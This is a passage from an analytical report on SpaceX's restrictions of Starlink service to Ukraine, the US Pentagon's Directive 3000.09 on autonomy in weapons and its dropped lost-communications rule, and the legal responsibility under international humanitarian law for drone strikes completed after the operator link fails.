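The contract only gives the provider a justification for using the other methods to disconnect users. Beskrestnov thinks the Americans will probably cite the terms of Ukraine's military tariff plan, which "haven't bothered anyone" for several years. A company that leaves a rule unenforced for that long can choose when to start enforcing it.

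A speed limit is a crude way to keep Starlink out of offensive war. Musk says Starlink is acceptable for defence and unacceptable for attack, yet the November cap of 160 km/h interfered with air defence at least as much as with attacks on trucks. The Hornet attack drone cruises slowly enough to keep its link, although a Ukrainian commander told The Kyiv Independent that the cap makes such drones easier to intercept. The interceptors that defend Ukrainian cities need to fly much faster. Even the older propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor that has to stay below 160 km/h cannot catch it from behind, let alone the jet-powered version.

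### One strike, an area or a class of use

"Musk vetoed a Ukrainian attack" can mean that a provider learned of one planned strike and blocked it. It can also mean that the provider withheld service from a whole area, whatever the purpose, or excluded a class of use everywhere, such as connecting anything that flies faster than a car.

Most of the evidence concerns SpaceX restricting service by area or type of use. The boundary around Crimea was apparently a standing rule that applied to fishing boats as well as drone boats, and the 2026 limits applied to every terminal moving above a certain speed. No documented case shows SpaceX tracking a particular weapon and disconnecting it shortly before impact, and the company probably could not tell from a terminal's position which truck or ship its operator was targeting.

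Musk's refusal over Crimea still came close to a veto over a single strike, because Ukraine had asked him for an exception and he knew which fleet the boats were to attack and roughly when. Anyone who can grant exceptions to a general rule ends up deciding on individual attacks once somebody asks for an exception. If Reuters is right, the Kherson order falls between a general rule and a veto over one strike, since it covered an area but interrupted a particular operation.

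Ukraine has also asked for a much larger exception. Starlink does not work over Russia, and in summer 2026 Zelensky asked Trump and other American officials to help get Musk's permission to use it to guide strikes there, according to Fortune (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that the defence ministry also sought more than $1 billion for it.

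### Whether a company should have a veto

Musk refused in 2022 because he feared escalation. A government fighting for survival may accept risks that endanger people in other countries, and nobody in its chain of command has a strong reason to speak for them. An outsider who controls something the attack needs can refuse on their behalf. If there was a real chance that sinking part of the Black Sea Fleet would lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon, one refusal by a company did little harm compared with what it might have prevented.

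The size of that chance is hard to judge. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with drone boats six weeks later, on 29 October 2022, and no wider war followed. Russia may have been more sensitive in September than in October, but the later attack makes Isaacson's "probably correctly" look too confident.

SpaceX can also argue that no company has to take part in a war. Musk wrote in October that offensive use would be "inappropriate for a commercial company", in a post that Antena 3's *Elon Musk dă vina pe Administrația Trump pentru restricționarea Starlink în Ucraina* (2026) reproduces. The company has staff and customers in many countries, and its satellites could become targets. This is a good argument for refusing a military contract, or for stating clearly at the start what the service may be used for. It is much weaker once an army has built its operations around the service, because a company's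 right to refuse to supply something doesn't entitle it to disable what it has already supplied.

Someone outside the chain of command also needs information about an attack to act as a check on it. A soldier who refuses to fire on a house has usually seen the house or heard the order. SpaceX sees positions and speeds, so its limits can't separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones. Its known objection to the 2022 attack, in which the boats were heading for warships, was not that the attack was unlawful.

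A more basic problem is that neither Ukrainians nor Americans elected Musk. When the US government restricts where Ukraine may fire American missiles, Congress can question the officials who decided. Musk controls the company, so nobody inside it can easily overrule him. He also has political opinions about the war, so Ukrainians can hardly regard him as a neutral guard against escalation. On the weekend when service returned, he answered "yes" to a user who had written that Zelensky needed to go.

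Ukraine had no procedure for appeal either. In October its officials called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out what had happened. The defence minister credited the restoration to "direct dialogue" by Zelensky, who thanked Trump and members of Congress, but the cap returned nineteen days later.

The same power to cut the link was used quite differently in the February register. An elected government asked for the register and adopted a resolution, and users learned how to register. The register blocked far more terminals than the reported Kherson order did, but Ukrainians whose service was wrongly cut knew which ministry to complain to.

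### Contracts, inquiries and rival networks

Military contracts were supposed to take the decision to cut the link away from the company. Reuters reports that the Pentagon has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield and has bought its own dedicated satellites. Ukraine has had access to Starshield since at least December 2024. But Starshield uses the ordinary Starlink satellites as its backbone. After October 2026, American officials disagreed about whether their government controlled the service Ukraine was using.

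Congress has had little success in finding out who authorized the limits on Ukraine's Starlink service. On 15 October, a bipartisan group of senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026). Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) reports that he declined. He told the senators that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). Two Democratic senators then gave SpaceX until 30 November to explain who had authorized the limits.

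Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, can apply stronger pressure. He wrote to the director of national intelligence that his committee cannot approve money for government systems that the government does not fully control, according to CNN reporting relayed by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The threat matters to SpaceX because the company expects to be the main contractor for such systems. It does less for Ukraine, because Ukraine would still depend on Washington even if Himes got everything he asked for.

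A second network would help Ukraine more. The European operator Eutelsat runs OneWeb, a smaller constellation in low orbit, and Amazon is building another. But Eutelsat planned to launch its next 32 replacement satellites on a SpaceX rocket on 30 November, according to a headline beside SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

### What a cut does to a weapon that can continue alone

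A provider can stop an attack by cutting the link only if the weapon needs the link to attack. A drone boat that an operator steers by video cannot find its target without a connection, so losing the link stops it, as it would have stopped American bombers under positive control.

Cutting the link does not stop a drone that can finish an attack by itself. Suppose twenty drones are heading for a supply road when the provider ends service there. Ten need an operator to approve a target and will turn back if they lose contact. The other ten will search the road for trucks and attack what they find. The cut stops the first ten, but the others continue, and their operators can no longer reject a bus that a drone has mistaken for a truck or call off an attack. The provider cannot tell the two groups apart, because their terminals look the same to the network.

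If the army expects more cuts, it has a reason next time to send weapons that can keep attacking without the link. Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries are already beyond this form of control. Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop them, and Lyukov suspected that the October restriction was part of that pressure. But he noted that it could not affect the refinery strikes, because Ukraine's long-range drones fly over Russia without Starlink. The restriction therefore affected weapons that a person was still watching, but not the attacks Washington most wanted to stop.

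There is little direct evidence that SpaceX's decisions have pushed Ukraine toward autonomy. Ukraine modified its drone boats after the failure off Crimea, but Euromaidan Press does not specify whether it gave them more autonomy or another radio. Russian jamming alone was a sufficient reason to develop target lock and area search. The units that lost service in October 2026 cancelled missions, and there are no reports that they switched their drones to automatic attack instead. Ukraine first asked for the link back, and in the summer it had been willing to pay a great deal to extend it. Its army evidently prefers to keep a person in contact with the drone when it can.

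That preference will weaken if the connection keeps failing for political reasons. Crews can learn where to expect jamming, but a provider can cut the link everywhere at once, including over the army's own rear, so all the drones that depend on it may become useless on the same night. To guard against that, a planner can buy a second satellite service that keeps the operator in control, if one exists with enough capacity, or spend about $100 per drone on software that can complete the end of the flight without the operator.

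A provider that objects to how its service is being used, but wants people to stay in control of the weapons, could give notice before it cuts the link. A Hornet can stay in the air for roughly two hours, so two hours' notice would let crews recall or finish every flight under way. It would also give them time to carry out the attack the provider wanted to prevent.

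## What US Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon do when communications fail

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs US military drones that can attack without their operators. Deputy defense secretaries signed both versions, Ashton Carter in November 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in January 2023. The 2023 version, which replaced the first, dropped its rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. Under the current policy, what a weapon may do depends little on whether it still has a link and much more on whether a person has already selected the target.

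The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones, or Ukraine.

### The lost-communications rule of 2012

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of such weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed.

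Under this rule, a drone could still hit a tank that its operator had marked before the jamming began, but it could not look for another one.

The rule was one of the conditions for taking a weapon through the ordinary approval process, not an absolute ban. If a weapon didn't meet those conditions, its developers could ask three top officials to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials could in principle have approved a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link.

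### What the 2023 version has instead

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, a procedure called senior review. Paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. Under paragraph 1.2.c, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior review.

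Suppose a drone normally attacks only targets its pilot marks, but its developers add a fallback mode in which it searches for targets after the link fails. The drone needs senior review because the fallback is an autonomous mode, even if crews hardly ever use that mode.

The two versions differ more when nobody intended the weapon to choose its own target. Suppose a software fault makes a drone switch to attacking another vehicle whenever its video link drops. Under the 2012 version, the designers would have broken a rule written for this situation. Under the current version, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what it is "intended" to engage, and only the general rules on testing and failure apply.

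Those general rules do cover jamming. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and weapons have to work as anticipated against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures, so a competent tester would jam the drone and watch what it does. But under the glossary's definition, developers only have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. They don't have to eliminate the risk by making it hold fire. A developer could cite this to argue against making a drone break off every attack when it loses its link. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that never engaging may be right for some weapons.

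Under paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the weapon has lost its link, it can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

A weapon that loses its link only has to stop when it reaches its time or area limit. If a drone has permission to search ten square kilometres for 30 minutes and loses its link after five, it may search for another 25. The commander chooses the time and the area, and the directive sets no maximum for either.

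The 2012 version had only the time limit. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that, with the geographic limit added, the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which is a softer standard.

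### Why the drafters dropped the rule

Neither the 2023 version's drafters nor its critics seem to have explained the deletion publicly. Scharre annotated the new text almost paragraph by paragraph, but he kept to the changes he considered most significant and does not mention this one. Human Rights Watch compared the two versions but does not discuss the lost-communications rule. It does report a Pentagon official's explanations for smaller edits, such as removing the word "control" in one place "for technical accuracy" and replacing "shall" with "will" to follow the department's style guide.

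Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, called the changes overall "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

The drafters may have thought the rule redundant. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to attack only selected targets, and that remains true when the link fails. The new condition about modes also appears where the old rule did in the directive, which suggests that it replaced that rule.

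The drafters may also have wanted to leave more room for autonomy under jamming. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the war in Ukraine among the reasons for the update, because it showed how electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted weapons. He also writes that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons. A drafter who wanted to correct that belief might have wanted to cut a sentence that sounded like a prohibition. The simpler explanation is that the sentence was redundant, but nothing published confirms either explanation.

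### Four weapons under the current definitions

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a selected target. An operator can select an individual target or a "specific target group". The 2023 glossary defines that term for the first time, as a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It does not cover a general class of targets or a specific type, such as a particular model of tank. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the directive, because the term had caused a lot of confusion.

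The table shows how these definitions apply to four weapons that have lost their operator link. It covers only their use in attack, not in defense of a base or vehicle, because some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review.

| What the weapon does | Class in 2023 | Senior review | Under the 2012 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes its attack on a locked tank | Semi-autonomous | No | Could continue |
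| Loses the lock and picks up a similar tank | Depends on whether its users intend it to accept a substitute | Only if they do | Had to leave the other tank alone |
| Attacks a particular formation | Semi-autonomous, but unclear once the formation scatters | No, while the formation holds | Could continue against that formation |
| Searches for any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes | Needed senior review too |

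**The locked tank** is the easy case. The directive's glossary expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to steer itself toward a target as long as an operator selected it. An American version of the Ukrainian target-lock modules would therefore need no senior review. The time between lock and impact doesn't affect the classification, so a 12-second dive and a four-minute chase toward a town are treated the same.

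A drone that loses sight of the tank its operator selected may attack a similar one instead. If the software was designed to find the same tank again and made a mistake, the drone is still semi-autonomous. If its developers let it accept any tank that looks similar enough, it has an autonomous mode. The directive's glossary counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will see only the selected targets when it switches on. By analogy, a drone that looks for its tank again is probably semi-autonomous if its crew has good reason to think that no similar tank is nearby.

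The deletion of the 2012 rule also matters most in this case. The current directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of US operations. If the drone switches to a farmer's tractor, the engagement is clearly unintended. If it switches to another enemy tank, a commander could say that he intended to destroy enemy tanks generally, so nothing went wrong. Under the old rule, either switch would have been a fault if the drone had lost its link.

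An operator can select a whole tank formation, and the software may then decide which tanks to hit first. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks.

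A tank driving at 30 km/h travels 10 km in 20 minutes, so if the tanks could have left in any direction, they might be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, which could also contain tanks from other units. Unless the software can recognise the individual tanks from the original formation, it is searching an area for a type of target, and the glossary excludes targets defined only by type. The brigade could argue that it chose those tanks and that the drones are only finding them again. That argument works if reconnaissance shows no other tanks nearby, but it weakens as time passes.

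A weapon set to attack **any tank of a given model** is autonomous, because the directive's glossary uses almost this exact example of what is not a specific target group. A smaller search area doesn't change that. Ukraine's mid-range drones would fall into this class if planners programmed them to look for launchers in general, but not if planners programmed them to find one launcher from a photograph.

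A weapon's class also depends on how people intend to use it, not just on what its software can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it engages. Under the directive, it could still be classed as semi-autonomous as long as nobody intends to let it engage without an operator's decision.

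A unit that faces heavy jamming may well want to use the weapon another way. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as space, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond the exempt categories without specific approval. An American brigade commander can therefore let crews switch on area search when they expect to lose the link only if someone has already approved that use.

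### Defensive weapons and a broken network

The directive is more permissive about defensive weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, has had an automatic mode since 1980 for when missiles arrive faster than a person can track them. Weapons like this are exempt from senior review if they defend against sudden or overwhelming attacks, fire only at equipment and have an operator who can intervene. The 2012 version also required them to be at the base or on the ship they were defending, with people nearby who could shut them down.

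The 2023 version drops that condition and lets the operator supervise the weapon over a network. Breaking Defense concludes that if the network goes down and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but the weapon could also kill people by mistake, as American Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

The definitions don't fully support that reading. Operators must be able to stop an "operator-supervised" weapon's engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that nobody can stop once an enemy jams the network is not operator-supervised and loses its exemption. To keep the exemption, it would have to hold fire when the link fails, and an enemy could then disarm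 it with a jammer. The directive does not settle which reading is right, and the 2012 rule would not have settled it either, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

A second new exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that, unlike the exemption for crewed ships and bases, it isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. He gives the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an automatic cannon that wanders near enemy tanks. The exemption allows it to fire only at equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

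### Senior review and the waiver

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force, that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Developers have to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and lawyers have to review it.

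The officials have to review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. If they had approved a drone for attacking warships at sea, for instance, a version for attacking trucks on roads would almost certainly need a new review.

Research and experiments don't need senior review, but a prototype does if a service wants to use it operationally and no exemption applies. If a weapon is exempt, the department has to document why before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box officials have to tick, so that a weapon doesn't pass through procurement without anyone considering the question.

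People outside the Pentagon cannot tell how well the senior review procedure works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In 2023 an official told advocacy groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

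The deputy defense secretary can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 version, all three reviewing officials had to request the waiver. The 2023 version replaced "and" with "or", so, as Scharre points out, any one of them can now request it alone. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers.

The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the rules on time and area or on testing, which are in other parts of the directive. The 2012 version explicitly excluded legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version omits that wording, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies such a weapon. A drone with a waiver must therefore still meet most of the same standards, but no top official has to confirm that it does.

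Officials are most likely to use the waiver during a war, when jamming is heavy and units urgently want weapons that work without a link. One official's request and one signature could then be enough to skip both reviews.

### Human judgment, but no human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although senior officers and officials often claim that US policy does. Horowitz points out that the phrase does not appear in the directive and that the drafters left it out on purpose.

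The mistaken belief that the directive requires a human in the loop has lasted for years. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In June 2026 a Pentagon official again cited Directive 3000.09 to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

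Horowitz explains the actual policy with a hypothetical air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the use of force, and a pilot launches the missile in an area where communications don't work. The missile then searches for a target with a camera and an algorithm, and nobody can override it. He thinks the commander and the pilot have both exercised judgment and remain accountable for the result. He compares this to the radar-guided missiles that American pilots already use. If the policy required constant supervision, it would rule out weapons that few people object to.

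This is a fair argument about missiles, because air-to-air combat involves few bystanders and the pilot has just seen the situation in which the missile will search. Someone who sends a drone to look for trucks behind enemy lines for half an hour decides much longer before the attack and knows much less about what the drone will find. Horowitz partly agrees. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight. But the directive has no rule for adjusting oversight to the battlefield. Human Rights Watch complains that it specifies neither what level of judgment is appropriate nor who decides.

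Horowitz names one exception, nuclear weapons. The US government promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. It therefore has an explicit rule for nuclear weapons, which Eisenhower's commanders could once have fired without reaching him, but no equivalent rule for a drone that loses its link.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. That is difficult if nobody can contact the weapon. A timer or an onboard check could end the attack, but only if the software can detect that something is wrong, and a drone that has misidentified a bus as a truck has no indication of the error.

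The directive is of only limited help to investigators. Since 2023, it has required a weapon's technology and data sources to be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". This should let a specialist find out how developers trained and tested the software, but it does not clearly require a record of a particular strike. A developer could document the training data thoroughly and still build a drone that stores no video after the link fails, or stores it only on a chip that the warhead destroys. Investigators would have more evidence if the next version of the directive required weapons to save the image they used to select a target and to transmit it whenever they had a signal, although a drone under continuous jamming might never be able to send it.

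### The revision that Trump ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available, though the department may have prepared a replacement without releasing it.

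A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warns that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He asked Hegseth six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

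Gallego's concern about enemy manipulation applies to lost communications, though none of the six questions is about them. He argues that an adversary might deliberately cause an incident so that a host country restricts American use of its bases. If a drone started searching for targets when jammed, an adversary who knew what its software mistakes for a truck could jam it and try to steer it toward the wrong target.

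Researchers have used the revision to propose new definitions. Just Security calls for the Pentagon to spell out how tightly operators must define a specific target group, with examples such as the scattered tanks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the term "autonomous weapon system" from the drone to any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. It argues that a program at headquarters may soon assign targets to hundreds of drones, so the important decision would no longer be made on board the drone.

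The CSIS proposal would close a gap. Suppose a program at headquarters assigns a truck to a drone, no person checks the choice, and the drone then loses its link and destroys the truck. Someone who examined only the drone would see an ordinary attack on an assigned target. The current definition already suggests otherwise, because the target has to come from an operator, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. But senior officials would then review the drone, while the software that chose the truck might escape review. The drawback of the CSIS definition is that it would cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and three busy officials could hardly examine each one carefully.

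Neither proposal would restore the lost-communications rule. Restoring it would take one sentence, and the rule would be most useful for weapons that are officially semi-autonomous, because senior officials don't review them.

Congress could make some of these requirements harder to change. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. That phrase is as vague in the bill as in the directive. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The reporting duty may matter more in practice, because the crew of a drone that has lost its link may not know that it hit the wrong target, and having to report such incidents gives the Pentagon a reason to find out. In June the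 bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president can create the command himself, but that some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. If the command is set up as planned and the current rules survive the revision, its head will be one of the combatant commanders who must stop units from switching on an unapproved autonomous mode.

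## Who is responsible in law for a strike completed after the link is lost

The Pentagon's directive governs which weapons American forces may field. When a strike has killed civilians, investigators in any country apply international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and criminal law. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had joined it, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but many of the same rules bind it as customary law, which applies to every state.

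Three versions of a hypothetical strike show how the rules apply. In each, a crew flies an explosive drone at 25 metres a second toward a road behind enemy lines.

- The ambulance: the operator locks onto a parked military truck from 1 km away. Five seconds later, jamming cuts the link in both directions. During the remaining 35 seconds an ambulance pulls up beside the truck, and the explosion kills two medics.
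- The tracking error: the operator locks onto the same truck and loses the link in the same way, but a civilian van drives past and the tracker jumps to it. The drone follows the van and kills the driver.
- The search: the operator marks nothing. The crew sends the drone to search ten square kilometres for military trucks, the link fails on the way, and the software mistakes the van for an army truck.

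### How the rules on attacks apply

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at military targets. They also may not attack indiscriminately, for example by firing without aiming at a specific military target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Article 57 of Protocol I, attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend some attacks.

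The ambulance strike probably broke none of these rules. The crew aimed at a military truck that the operator had seen. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Swedish institute SIPRI, points out that proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expected, not on the harm that followed. If the road was quiet and the crew had no reason to expect an ambulance, the strike did not violate these rules, even though it tragically killed the medics.

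Lawyers disagree about the tracking error. Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and nobody decided to attack the van. Some scholars conclude that a mistaken attack doesn't breach that rule. Others think that attackers who are indifferent to what they hit have attacked indiscriminately. According to Bo and colleagues, the United States holds that unintended harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm by their autonomous weapons even when a malfunction caused them.

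A court would also want to know how often the tracker fails. If it jumps to another vehicle once in ten thousand flights, the crew could reasonably rely on it. If it often jumps when vehicles pass each other and the crew knew this, locking on to a target near moving traffic was at least careless. There is no agreed error rate above which relying on the tracker becomes careless. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and conclude that nobody can answer this in the abstract.

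The crew that ordered the search is in the weakest position, because nobody on it looked at the van. It could argue that checking the area and the software's test results was all it could do under jamming. But it could have waited for reconnaissance or used a drone that needs an operator to mark a target. How much checking the law demands depends partly on the target. A radar is military by nature, so an attacker can rely more on technical indicators to identify it than to identify a van, which becomes a military target only through its use.

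It is also unclear whether the search was aimed at a "specific" military target. It may have been if the trucks belonged to one convoy that the crew had identified. That is much harder to argue if the only description was "military trucks in these ten square kilometres", especially in a town, where Protocol I forbids bombarding clearly separate targets as if they were one.

### The duty to cancel an attack nobody can stop

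Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the ambulance version, the harm to two medics might well be excessive relative to the value of destroying one parked truck. But the operator has no picture, so nothing has become apparent to anyone. The drone's camera may have filmed the ambulance clearly, but no person knows what it recorded because no one can see the image.

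If only the uplink failed, the operator would see the ambulance arrive but couldn't call the drone off. The treaty text makes no exception for this, but the ICRC's wording of the customary rule requires each party only to do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack, and lawyers usually take feasible to mean practically possible. The operator must therefore keep sending the abort command and try any other channel, but hasn't broken the law if nothing works.

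If only the downlink failed, the operator would have to decide whether to abort without a picture of the target. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, explains that attackers must take account of changes on the ground as well as earlier estimates of civilian harm. Continuing seems reasonable if the target is on an empty road and ten seconds remain before impact, but a careful operator should probably abort if the target is near houses and a minute remains.

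So the duty to cancel an attack doesn't bind someone who cannot cancel it. If this were the only rule, an army could escape the duty by building weapons that nobody can recall.

### How an expected loss of the link changes the decision to launch

Losing the link doesn't release an attacker from Article 57, because the article also applies to the people who plan an attack or decide on it. If they expect jamming near the target, they know before launch that nobody will be able to react if an ambulance appears, so they have to count that risk in the harm they expect.

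If vehicles pass the parked truck at random, on average once every ten minutes, the chance that at least one arrives during 35 seconds without a link is about 6%. If the truck drives off and the drone chases it for four minutes along a road with the same traffic, the chance rises to 33%. On a street where a vehicle passes every 20 seconds, the chance is 83% even for a parked truck. A crew that attacks on that street can't claim afterwards that it expected no civilians.

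With a reliable link, the crew could have locked on anyway and relied on breaking off if somebody came. The same attack can therefore be lawful when the link is good and unlawful when the crew expects to lose it. I think this is the most useful legal answer to the lost-link problem, because a crew that expects to be unable to recall the weapon must meet a stricter test at launch.

Bo and colleagues report a debate over whether precautions apply only at the moment of attack or also earlier, including when somebody programs the weapon. Protocol I defines an attack but doesn't specify when one begins. If the attack begins at launch, the crew decided on it and must take all the precautions. If it begins only when the software finds the van, no person decided on it, and a duty addressed to those who decide on attacks would bind nobody. That absurd result counts against the second reading. Article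 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, which covers the flight to the search area on either reading.

### Shells, missiles and a train in Serbia

Armies have long used weapons that they can't call back after firing. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 km away is in the air for about a minute. A fire-and-forget anti-tank missile follows the image its gunner locked onto, and the gunner can take cover as soon as it leaves the tube. Neither weapon is unlawful just because it can't be called back. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I accepts that attackers may be unable to see a distant target, but calls for even greater caution when they can't.

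A case close to the ambulance version occurred during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A NATO aircraft fired at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the weapon was in flight. The crew then fired a second weapon at the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. In 2000, a committee reviewing the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the prosecutor should not open an investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the second shot was reckless.

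By the second shot, the crew could have known about the train. Similarly, a drone crew that watches its first drone veer toward a van could know of the danger before launching another with the same software into the same traffic.

The comparison with shells supports the drone crew only up to a point, because a drone's makers can often program it to break off after losing its link, while no gunner can choose a shell that turns away when a bus appears. Article 57 requires attackers to consider which means and methods would harm fewer civilians, so an army that has such a setting needs a reason not to use it. It will usually have one, since jamming would otherwise stop the attack, and the article's term "feasible" takes military needs into account. That reason is good when the target is a truck on a road at the front, but poor if the truck is in a village and the army could wait an hour for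 it to leave.

### Why recklessness may not be a war crime

An attack can break the law of armed conflict without anyone having committed a crime. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. Article 30 generally requires "intent and knowledge" for crimes under the statute. Under that article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

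People are reckless if they foresee that their conduct may cause a forbidden result and take that risk without justification. Foreseeing that a result may occur falls short of foreseeing that it will, so many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Others argue that the statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law in which a person foresees a likely result and accepts it. Bo and colleagues treat the question as open.

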